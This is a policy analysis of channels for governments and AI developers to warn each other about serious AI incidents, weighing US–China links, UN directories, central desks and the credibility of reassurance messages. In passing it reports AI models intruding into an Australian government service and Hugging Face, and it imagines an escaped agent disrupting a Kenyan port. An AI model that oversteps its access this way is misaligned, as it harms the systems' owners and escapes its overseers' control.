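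On 2 December the NSA, citing disclosures from AI companies, urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said the company had also been briefed, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026).

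The companies told the US government, which told the British government through an intelligence partnership much older than modern AI. The companies' statement does not mention a private warning to China.

None of the reporting rules would have required a report of this discovery. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, companies report incidents to American states or European authorities. In this case the models had done what the researchers asked, and nobody had been harmed. The September agreement between Washington and Beijing might cover such a discovery, but neither government has published a definition of an incident. Under the IAPS definition, a successful test would probably not count as an incident.

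China had good reason to want a warning. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that any system using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography might be affected. Both methods are very common, and China's own public-key standard, SM2, uses elliptic curves.

But Washington had strong reasons to say little. The NSA spies on Chinese communications, and a weakness is most useful to it while China does not know about it. China could also use the weakness against others. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security", which suggests that capable states are the main danger. If Washington had named even the algorithm, Chinese mathematicians would have known where to look.

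A private message could have avoided these problems if it had included only what the NSA was about to publish: that a warning was coming, that no attack had prompted it, and that operators should upgrade. It might have slightly reduced the confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that seemingly mixed messages from government and industry that week left even cyber security experts unsure how serious the threat was. But Beijing would mainly have wanted to know whether the Americans could already read its traffic, and would have had no reason to believe a denial.

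A Chinese company might make the next such discovery. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to withstand future computers, 25 of which the researchers rated critical. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says its latest internal model found previously unknown flaws in cryptographic designs and turned some theoretical attacks into ones that take seconds or minutes.

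Chinese rules from 2021 forbid people to share undisclosed vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. If MiniMax found a flaw in an American company's product, it could therefore warn that company but apparently not CAISI. The underlying mathematics has no single supplier, so if MiniMax found a weakness there, it is unclear whom it could warn abroad. A government channel would be most useful in that case, provided Beijing was willing to disclose the weakness.

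### The request for Mythos

The best-known direct approach to an American developer came at a closed Track II meeting that the Carnegie Endowment held in Singapore in the spring of 2026. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the company's Mythos model, and the company refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, summarising a New York Times report, adds that the exchange alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

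MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the refusal to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They also note that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos so they could strengthen their defences, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions.

The refusal is weak evidence about how Anthropic would handle an emergency. Access to Mythos would have let the recipient look for flaws in any software, including American software. A warning that Mythos had found a flaw in a Chinese hospital's computers would carry much less risk, and Anthropic could send one without sharing the model.

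The National Security Council took up a private conversation from an unofficial meeting, and officials in Washington assumed that the Chinese government was behind it. A company lawyer who remembered this would probably tell an engineer not to answer a call from Shanghai until somebody had spoken to the White House. That would be sound legal advice, but it would remove most of the speed that makes direct contact attractive.

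The law soon became stricter as well. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). If an emergency had occurred in those two weeks, Anthropic would have had to ask whether it could let a Chinese engineer test the model to reproduce a fault.

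### Should companies in rival countries talk directly?

Direct contact between companies would save time. If a developer's agent were running on a Chinese provider's servers, the developer could send the servers' internet addresses to the provider in minutes. Government channels would route the addresses through two agencies in each country before they reached anyone who could switch the servers off.

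A basic version of this already exists, since cloud companies publish contact details that anyone can use to report abuse. The developer could write that programs at certain addresses are using stolen passwords and ask the company to stop them, without revealing a trade secret. But the message might go unread among thousands of ordinary complaints. An agreed contact and format would make that less likely.

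The Frontier Model Forum offers some evidence that competitors can share safety information. It reports that its members' first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security. But its members are all American companies, and they first needed legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum wants to include other frontier developers, but it has not said whether that could include Chinese companies.

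Trade secrets would be a bigger problem between rivals in the United States and China. In September three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusations unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). An American developer would be reluctant to tell one of these companies how an agent had got past its safeguards. The Chinese company might also expect the FBI to read its reply.

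Export-control law is a related obstacle, because a detailed explanation of the agent's abilities might give away controlled technology, though a list of server addresses does not. Staff would have trouble judging what is controlled during an emergency, so the Commerce Department would need to tell them in advance what they may send without asking.

Antitrust law seems easier to manage. Competitors risk breaking it when they agree on prices or release dates, and an incident message doesn't need to include either. The legal risk would grow if the contact developed into regular talks about slowing development, which some people would welcome on safety grounds.

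Liability is harder to limit, because a message such as "our agent entered your network" could become evidence in a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Governments could agree that a first notice is not an admission of fault, but a court in the other country might still treat it as one.

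Companies also have their own interests, so a developer might play down an accident to protect its reputation, or exaggerate a rival's accident. In a September essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for continued restrictions on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). If Anthropic then warned Beijing that a Chinese model was dangerous, officials there could easily see the warning as part of the same campaign. Even if the warning were accurate, they would have no quick way to verify it.

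China already distrusts the American developers considerably. Beijing publicly rejected Amodei's call (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026), and two weeks earlier it had rebuked Anthropic while setting terms for the official dialogue (Bloomberg, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, 2026). Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. He was writing in CAC's journal (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026), and CAC is one of the agencies most likely to receive a warning about an American model.

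Some engineers share this distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. He was worried about who would control the technology, so he might still accept an accurate list of compromised servers from either company.

These objections apply much more strongly to a general exchange between companies than to a message to stop a particular intrusion. A reasonable compromise would let companies send each other addresses, times and requests to stop a program, with copies to both governments. Questions about intent, the model's abilities and the cause of the accident would go through officials. The copies would prevent two companies from quietly settling an incident while their governments were still trying to identify the attacker and the target.

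### What developers have said about a channel

Developers' published views on related subjects only partly indicate how they would treat a US–China channel. OpenAI helped run the 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures, which shows early interest, but the workshop proceedings do not commit the company to anything.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to explore sharing information with "government partners". It recommends that companies prepare procedures and get to know outside contacts before they need them. This advice is meant mainly for domestic reporting, but a developer that followed it would also be much better prepared to help with a call to Beijing.

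In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and that everyone could deal with the weaknesses by following the NSA's advice. Companies in different countries could all take those precautions without talking to each other. Amodei's September essay came closer to describing an emergency that would require such contact. It warned that AI agents could dominate the internet within months unless research slowed down. If that happened, American developers would need Chinese network operators to shut down some of the servers, whatever either side thought about chip exports.

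## Channels among more than two states

If AI agents spread across the internet, many of the servers they used would be outside the United States and China. Suppose a French company's agent, running on rented servers in Singapore, breaks into the computers of the port of Mombasa in Kenya, stopping cranes and removing containers from the port's records. The planned US–China channel would not help, because none of the three governments belongs to it.

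At the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London in December 2025, experts noted that a serious AI incident in one country can come from a model built in a second and running on infrastructure in a third, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*.

### What changes with each new member

Ten governments would need 45 lines to give every pair its own. In general, n states need n(n−1)/2 lines, because each state has n−1 partners and each line serves two states. All 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528. If the ten governments connected to one shared desk instead, they would need only 10 connections, and an eleventh member would add one connection instead of ten lines. The equipment is relatively cheap, but for each line two governments would also have to agree on forms, translations and tests, and have someone available to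 answer.

A government with several partners also has to decide whom to tell first. If French officials telephoned nine governments one after another, at 20 minutes a call, the calls would take three hours. The order would also matter politically, since Kenyan officials would resent learning that Paris had called Washington before Nairobi. A sensible rule would put the victim first (here Kenya), then whoever can stop the system (here Singapore). Without such a rule, officials will probably call friendly governments first, much as Washington told London about the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026.

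Deciding who may read a message is harder. The port's technicians need to know which flaw the agent used, but the same details would help anyone trying to break into another port that runs the same software. The sender could give Kenya the full report and the other members a short summary. Those members would then wonder what was missing, particularly if their own ports used the software.

False alarms also reach more people when more states share a channel. Suppose each of ten governments sends one mistaken alert a year. On a line between two of them, each office would receive one. If every alert went to every member, each office would receive nine, and the ten offices would have 90 copies to assess in total.

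One mistake can also look like several independent warnings. France might tell Kenya that an AI agent has escaped control, and Singapore might then pass on the same warning, which it also got from France. Kenyan officials could take the second message as confirmation of the first, though both came from the same engineer's mistaken report. Each alert should therefore name its original source, and any correction should go to everyone who received the alert. Reaching them all is difficult if governments passed the alert on by telephone and nobody recorded who was told.

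### A directory of contact points

The simplest design is a list of people to call, and the UN already has one for cyber incidents. UN members agreed on it by consensus in July 2023, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened it in May 2024. Participating governments name diplomatic and technical contacts, and more than 100 had joined within a year. The UN office maintains the list but does not relay messages or judge whether they are accurate, so a Kenyan official who wanted to reach Singapore would look up the contact there and get in touch directly.

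Governments do not have to negotiate 45 agreements to use such a list, but each call still connects only two of them, so a government that needs to reach several others must call them one by one. The UN office regularly sends test messages to check that the contacts work, but a reply does not show that the person could get a rogue agent switched off.

Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, similarly warned at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that rules remain strong only on paper if no institution can carry them out. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) is a record of the session. He was talking about national regulation, but a contact without an agency to support them would have the same problem.

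Extending the cyber directory to AI would be easy. Governments could add an AI specialist to their entries or agree that the existing technical contact accepts calls about AI. With the second option, staff at a port whose cranes had stopped would not need to know whether an AI agent or ordinary malicious software was responsible. But a cyber contact in Paris might not know anyone at the company that built the agent, and the directory lists only governments.

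On 9 November 2026, heads of state and government and company chiefs signed a declaration supporting "rapid alert systems" that would use existing cyber security arrangements where possible. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. An earlier list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) had only six, so three joined within about a day. Neither the United States nor China signed, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did.

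The signatories also saw value in sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, including between governments. They agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it might cover. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement. For an alert system, the lack of penalties seems less serious than the lack of a named office to receive alerts.

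### A desk that receives and relays alerts

The New Delhi session also produced the clearest recent statement in favour of a central desk. The moderator asked Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, whether governments should prioritise an international incident-response centre. Cormann thought coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important piece of safety infrastructure, and that a centre could grow out of them.

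He described a gradual process. Under a reporting framework that the G7 countries began in Hiroshima, 25 organisations in nine countries had already described how they manage AI risks. The next stage would be sharing information about failures and near misses, using a common framework for incident reports. Over time this could become a centre that coordinates alerts between governments and AI laboratories, without exposing companies to commercial or legal penalties for reporting in good faith.

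This could plausibly lead to a shared form and regular reporting, but it seems less likely to lead to a desk staffed at night. A company can take weeks to describe its risk management, and no foreign government needs to act on the description when it arrives. Cormann did not set a date or explain who would staff the centre, and the session did not settle the centre's legal authority.

In the Mombasa case, the French developer might know only that an agent was missing, while the port knew only that its cranes had stopped. If both reported to a desk, its staff could connect the two reports, ask Singapore to shut down the servers, and warn other ports, which a directory could not do. The staff would also know exactly who had received the alert, so they could correct a mistake quickly.

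Participants in the Athens Roundtable recommended that international institutions set up secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, and pay for training and equipment where governments lack them. They preferred interoperable reporting systems to uniform ones, so Kenya and France, for example, could keep different reporting laws as long as each could read the other's reports. The Future Society presents these as ideas with notable support among 36 participants from 12 countries, not as a consensus. Some participants doubted that states with different institutions and tolerance for risk would adopt common standards.

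They also recommended trusted intermediaries, modelled on the centres through which American industries share news of cyber threats. These would collect sensitive reports and pass them on without names, which might persuade nervous companies to report more. Anonymity is less useful in an emergency, because Singapore would need the addresses of the servers, and those would immediately identify the cloud provider.

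Nuclear safety offers a working precedent. Under a 1986 convention, a state that has a nuclear accident likely to affect another country must notify that country, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and China are both parties. Governments concluded the convention within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, which outsiders first noticed when workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. An AI desk would depend on reports from developers and victims, because neighbouring countries have no instrument that detects an escaped agent.

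The International Dialogues on AI Safety is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Venice in September 2024, the participants called for an international body that would bring together countries' AI safety authorities. The body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of preparations, including registration of models, disclosure to governments, and "tripwires", meaning agreed warning signs that require a response. The desk could use a register to find out which company to call about the agent in Mombasa. But the scientists did not design an alert procedure, and a body that made sure states took these steps would be more like a regulator than a channel for passing messages between states.

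Any desk would also be an attractive target, since its files would list weaknesses that members had not yet repaired. A successful attack could shut down the whole system when members needed it, although two governments with their own line could still talk.

### A shared secure network

Members of a shared network can message one another directly, without a desk relaying the messages. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank where Kelly and colleagues work, has proposed such a network, called CATALINK. It is meant to help leaders prevent a conflict from starting or escalating, and the original concern was nuclear war, not AI.

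CATALINK combines a simple device for sending messages with a mesh network, in which each station can pass on traffic for the others. If one route fails, the message takes another, so leaders could keep talking when the internet or telephone system was down. The designers favour open technology that rival governments can inspect for hidden weaknesses. Connecting every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states would take 36 separate lines, but on CATALINK each state would need only its own equipment. There is no public sign that these governments have adopted it.

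Independence from the internet would be useful if an AI agent had disrupted ordinary communications or if officials suspected that the agent was reading their email. But a network for AI incidents would need the same technical staff as any other channel, and probably a way for the engineers to use it without going through their leaders.

Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including the United States and Russia, have exchanged military notifications over a shared computer network since the early 1990s. This is reasonable evidence that rivals can maintain such a network for routine messages, although China does not belong to the organization. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 suggest that a shared network becomes harder to secure as membership grows, because every state has to upgrade its encryption and one slow member could expose messages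 sent to all.

The table compares the three designs for an alert that several states need to see.

| Design | Who passes the alert on | Who can read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory, such as the UN's for cyber incidents | The sender contacts each state | The states that the sender contacts | Slow when many states need the news |
| Central desk, such as the centre Cormann described | The desk's staff | The desk and the members it chooses | Members have to trust the desk, and all depend on it |
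| Shared network, such as CATALINK | The network's equipment | One member, several or all, as the sender decides | Every member has to keep its equipment secure |

Governments could combine these designs fairly easily. A directory is cheap enough to set up first, and a desk could later use the same contacts. For most AI incidents the desk looks more valuable than the network, because victims are more likely to lack an explanation of what happened than a means of communication.

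### What states without advanced models gain

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told the New Delhi session that smaller states rely on technology that comes from abroad and often falls outside their jurisdiction. She added that when something goes wrong, policymakers may not see clearly how such systems work (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*). For Kenya, the main benefit of a channel would be that someone had to take its call. A government that writes through an agreed channel has a better chance of reaching an engineer than a port manager who writes to a foreign AI company and may get an automatic reply.

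These states can also contribute information, because they have data centres, network operators and millions of users and may see a failure before the developer does. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary trial in October 2026 in which governments, businesses and other users would report serious failures and near misses. He proposed it because most current information on frontier AI safety comes from developers.

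Participants would first agree on categories and on what to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports. Wong compared this to aviation, where reviews of incidents and near misses have helped improve safety standards. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he did not want the lessons from a serious incident to stay within one country or company. Such reporting is meant for learning after the event, but governments could also use its categories and contacts for urgent alerts.

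Wong made the suggestion at a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. The hosts said afterwards that experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety, but they did not set a timetable or say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

A small state would still have to pay for its end of the channel, and even the five people needed to staff one post around the clock are a lot for a government with few AI specialists. Neighbouring states could share an office. Southeast Asian governments have already created an ASEAN AI Safety Network, and a regional duty desk would be a practical use for it, provided each member kept someone in its own government who could act on a warning.

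### Two states or many?

Elmgren and Koh would start with the United States and China alone, partly because a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing political agendas. For example, if each government had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a draft, two governments would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, while ten would all accept it only about 35 per cent of the time.

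The two countries are also the most likely to need to reassure each other after an accident. A general explaining a stray vessel near Taiwan does not need eight other governments on the call, and might say less if they were listening. This seems a very strong argument for a private link for reassurance between rivals.

The argument for a US–China channel is weaker for accidents that nobody would mistake for an act of war. Such a channel would have been irrelevant to the OpenAI model's intrusion in Australia, for example. As an American ally, Australia has many ways to reach Washington and hardly needed a new one, but Kenya has fewer. Companies in Canada, France and Japan also build models, and anyone with enough computers can run an open-weight model, so the government that most needs to send a warning may not be in Washington or Beijing.

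Elmgren and Koh accept that other states might join later. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the US–China dialogue growing into what the OECD calls a trans-governmental network, in which specialists from many governments meet regularly. The closest existing example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, but it excluded China. If a US–China group expanded instead, newcomers would have to accept forms and definitions that the two largest powers had already settled.

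Waiting for a worldwide agreement is risky. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only after a crisis. The nuclear convention of 1986 fits this view, since it came after Chernobyl. Two governments that can agree now should therefore not wait for the others, who can also proceed without them. Washington and Beijing could build their private link while a wider group tries out Wong's reporting categories. If both channels used the same basic fields for the time, the affected systems and the action requested, an officer could copy a warning from one to the other without rewriting it.

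### Global bodies and a channel without rules

The United States and China disagree about who should govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate. He had gone further in Shanghai in July, when he asked for shared governance rules and technical standards.

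Beijing wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance and has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States prefers other partners. MacCarthy and Schonander mention an idea, raised at a G7 meeting, for an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. They would keep both projects separate from the US–China talks, and would keep any wider forum that grew out of those talks "rigidly non-regulatory".

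Taken literally, Trump's objection does not apply to a list of telephone numbers, because such a list cannot stifle anything. The United States joined the consensus on the UN's cyber directory, though under the previous administration, and has belonged to the nuclear notification convention for decades. The United States could support a similar arrangement for AI without changing its position on regulation.

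American officials may still worry about what an alert system would lead to, and some of its supporters have given them reason to worry. In September, 22 leaders endorsed a statement that asked for shared reporting of serious safety incidents (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capabilities. Officials in Washington could easily see the reporting as the first step towards that institution. Supporters who want American participation would do better to propose the alert system by itself, with a written assurance that an alert creates no duty to change a model or stop its release.

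China would probably welcome a UN desk, since it wants more countries to have a say, but it may expect the desk to develop standards as well. If China tried to place the desk inside its own organisation, the United States would be unlikely to send anything there. China would be unlikely to send anything to an OECD desk, because it is not a member and Chinese experts already object to joining frameworks that others have written.

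The choice of host may therefore matter more than the wording of the form. A UN office that only keeps a list of contacts, as the disarmament office does for cyber, would include both powers, and neither would have much to object to. Kenya would still have to call Paris and Singapore itself, but officials in Mombasa would at least know whom to ask for.

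## Would a channel help? The argument and the objections

In May 2026, just after Trump's visit to Beijing, three US senators differed on whether the US should talk to China about AI. According to Semafor, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted more detail. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks because both countries would face threats and needed some agreement on limits. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

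The senators were discussing the planned dialogue, since the governments had not yet announced an incident channel. Blumenthal's doubts apply to a channel as well, because its users would have to believe each other's messages and reveal something in their own. The case for a channel rests on five claims:

1. A government can mistake an AI event for an attack, or the event can do damage across a border.
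2. Ordinary diplomacy is too slow to explain the event, or the diplomats know too little about it.
3. The other government would answer.
4. It would believe the message.
5. The costs are small.

A reassurance works only if the first four are all true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true in a given crisis, independently of the others, all four would be true about 41 per cent of the time. That could justify setting up a cheap channel but not relying on it much. A plain notification needs less, because a technician can block a list of internet addresses without believing anything about the sender's intentions.

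### Could an AI accident look like an attack?

Experts in both China and the United States accept that an AI accident could lead to a confrontation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has warned that a government might read a malfunction as a deliberate attack, as aisafetychina reported, and an article in China-US Focus argues that an accidental cyberattack could quickly become a confrontation. The two governments have also misread each other when no machine had malfunctioned. According to Crisis Group's *Risky Competition*, Beijing took a series of American actions in autumn 2020 as signs of a possible plan to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea. An uncrewed vessel drifting towards one of those outposts then would plausibly have made the alarm worse.

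A sceptic can reply that there is no public case of an AI accident bringing two states close to war. Nobody took the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face for an act of war. The evidence for this risk comes from older technology, and *Call me, maybe*, Founders Pledge's review of hotlines, recounts two episodes. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American early-warning radars, and the US Air Force suspected that the Soviet Union had jammed them before a first strike. Nuclear bombers were preparing to take off when a commander learned the real cause. In March 2022 India launched a missile into Pakistan by mistake, and Pakistan prepared to strike back.

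Neither incident led to war, so they show both that people can mistake a technical fault for an attack and that they may wait before acting. The 1967 case is a weak argument for a hotline, because the American commander got the explanation from an American solar forecasting centre, and a Soviet denial would probably have been less convincing. In an AI incident, the receiving government's own technical assessor might likewise help more than the caller.

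It is much easier to show that AI incidents can cross borders, since an OpenAI model has already entered an Australian government service. A channel could help stop that kind of damage even if no government ever mistook an accident for an attack.

### Is ordinary diplomacy too slow?

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through a Western Union messenger, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at one point replied to President Kennedy over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) calls the inability to communicate effectively a "glaring deficiency" that the crisis exposed.

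Officials now have mobile phones and encrypted messages, so Bessent could call He Lifeng today. *Call me, maybe* suggests that leaders and their staff can build an unofficial network of hotlines by exchanging numbers, as Trump did with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. The review concludes that new hotlines would probably add little, because the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have them.

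But if a quick call reaches the wrong person, the message still has to pass through several offices. Stokes and Cooper give an example from space in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (2020). When American officers wanted to warn China of a possible collision in orbit, the message used to go from their space operations centre to the Pentagon, the State Department, the US embassy in Beijing and finally a contact at the Chinese foreign ministry. In 2015 the two governments announced a direct link between the American centre and a Chinese institute that tracks satellites.

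This is a closer precedent for an AI channel than the Moscow hotline, because it connects specialists who need to exchange technical facts about an accident. It shows that two governments can remove most of the intermediaries, but it is not evidence that the specialists would be free to talk during a serious dispute.

Governments can also fail to consult each other even when they have enough time. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) recall that in 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously, and China entered the war. A direct line might have helped, but only if someone in Washington had wanted to use it.

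### Would Beijing answer?

China has agreed to several crisis links with the United States but has seldom used them in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland, two American specialists on China, think Washington should stop expecting it to. The pattern has at least three possible explanations, which have different implications for an AI channel.

One explanation is that officials lack authority. According to Freeman and McFarland, lower-level Chinese officials who dealt directly with a foreign government could face charges of foreign influence, so nobody wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Stokes and Cooper report that Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, also blames collective decision-making in Beijing. On this account, an AI channel would fail for the same reason unless the leadership authorised the channel's duty officers in advance.

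Another explanation is that silence is a tactic. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China deliberately refuses and delays calls to show resolve and exert pressure, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists have described crises as opportunities to gain leverage. Swaine, an American scholar of Chinese foreign policy, however, concludes from many discussions with Chinese scholars, officials and officers that China's leaders see crises as disruptive, with few elements of opportunity. Both accounts could be partly right, since a leader who wanted to avoid a crisis may still bargain hard once it has begun.

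The Jamestown Foundation article offers a more hopeful reading, that Beijing answers calls when it sees an immediate danger of escalation and ignores them when it doesn't. The PLA took General Milley's call in 2020, when it feared an attack, but China refused Lloyd Austin's after the balloon incident in 2023, when it had less reason to fear one. If this reading is right, Beijing would be most likely to answer when it suspected that an AI accident was the start of an attack, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

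Two calls are not enough to establish this. Another difference between them is that the United States had shot down a Chinese aircraft just before the 2023 call and had done nothing comparable before the one in 2020. A 2016 incident involving an uncrewed machine is also evidence against it. The crew of a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, and then ignored the request.

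The record is thin in any case. Stokes and Cooper cite a count of only four uses of the Defense Telephone Link from 2008 to 2014. They also mention a Pentagon report that the PLA once used the link to request a call with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea, so Chinese officers do not object to it on principle.

The best practical reply to this objection is to ask less of the person who receives the message. Ruhl has suggested a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying, and Freeman and McFarland support the idea. A junior officer in Beijing could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing China to anything. This would suit notifications very well, since most of their value comes from being received. It would help less with questions, and Stokes and Cooper note a worry that China might answer only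 to stall.

Freeman and McFarland also recommend a non-partisan American coordinator who would stay in office when administrations changed, and unofficial contacts, which helped in 2020 by conveying Chinese fears to the Pentagon. These measures, like the regular talks that Kelly and colleagues want, might make leaders more likely to answer, but none would stop a leader who had decided to refuse.

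### Would anyone believe the message?

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses despite their mistrust. Getting one state to believe another's reassurance is harder than getting them to cooperate, since an attacker could send the same reassurance. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a call could change the receiver's mind.

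Suppose that Chinese officials detect an American AI agent in a power company's network and think attack and accident equally likely. They expect Washington to call after 90 per cent of accidents. They also expect an attacker to send a false reassurance 30 per cent of the time. In 200 such events, half of them accidents, they would see the following:

| | Accidents | Attacks | Chance of an attack |
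|---|---|---|---|
| Washington calls | 90 | 30 | 30 out of 120, or 25% |
| Washington is silent | 10 | 70 | 70 out of 80, or 87.5% |

A reassuring call lowers the officials' estimate of the probability of an attack from 50 to 25 per cent. They should still not relax completely, because one such call in four comes from an attacker.

If attackers also call 90 per cent of the time, 90 of every 180 calls come from attackers. The probability stays at 50 per cent, and the officials learn nothing from the call, however quickly it arrives or however sincere the caller sounds. A reassurance is useful only if attackers are less willing or less able to send it.

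The effect of a call also depends on how likely the officials thought an attack was beforehand. With the original figures, a call divides the odds of an attack by three. If relations were so bad that the officials initially put the chance at 90 per cent, or odds of nine to one, the call would lower the odds to three to one, which is still a 75 per cent chance. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* describes American and Chinese leaders as prone to distrust and worst-case assumptions about each other, so a high starting figure is quite realistic. The same honest call would therefore achieve much less in a crisis over Taiwan than in a quiet month.

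At least one leader has sent a false account over a hotline. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the Washington–Moscow line to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) found that Carter wrote in the margin that the leaders who had "requested" the troops had been assassinated. Carter then called the reply false on television. The lie failed because Carter had other evidence, which a government facing a strange intrusion may not have.

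The caller can also make a message harder to fake. If Washington sent the addresses of the servers that control the agent and asked China to shut them down, an attacker who sent the same message would lose the attack. If such a message follows 80 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of attacks, the probability of an attack after receiving it would be about 6 per cent. A navy could do something similar by telling the PLA where a stray vessel was and giving it permission to disable the vessel. This is the most convincing answer to the fear of false reassurance, though the vessel may carry secrets that the navy would not want to lose.

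A record of honest messages also helps, because attackers who are known to value the channel might be reluctant to ruin it by lying. But such a record also makes a single lie more effective, and a government planning one decisive attack would care little about its reputation afterwards. Officials should therefore not stand down their defences because of a message alone, however reliable the sender has been.

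### When silence looks guilty

A channel can make an innocent government look much guiltier if it fails to call, a danger that supporters seldom discuss. The table's second row shows the effect. If Chinese officials hear nothing, their estimate of the chance that Washington is guilty stays at 50 per cent when there is no channel, but rises to 87.5 per cent when there is one, because they expect an innocent government to use it. Washington does not call in ten of the 100 accidents.

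A channel could reduce the risk of war with a nervous government but raise it with a cautious one, because the effect depends on how certain officials want to be before they retaliate. A nervous government that acts at 40 per cent certainty would, without a channel, retaliate in all 200 cases. With one, it would retaliate only after silence, sparing 90 of the 100 accidents, although 30 attackers would fool it. A cautious government that waits for 80 per cent certainty would never retaliate without a channel. With one, it would retaliate after silence, and ten of its 80 strikes would be responses to accidents.

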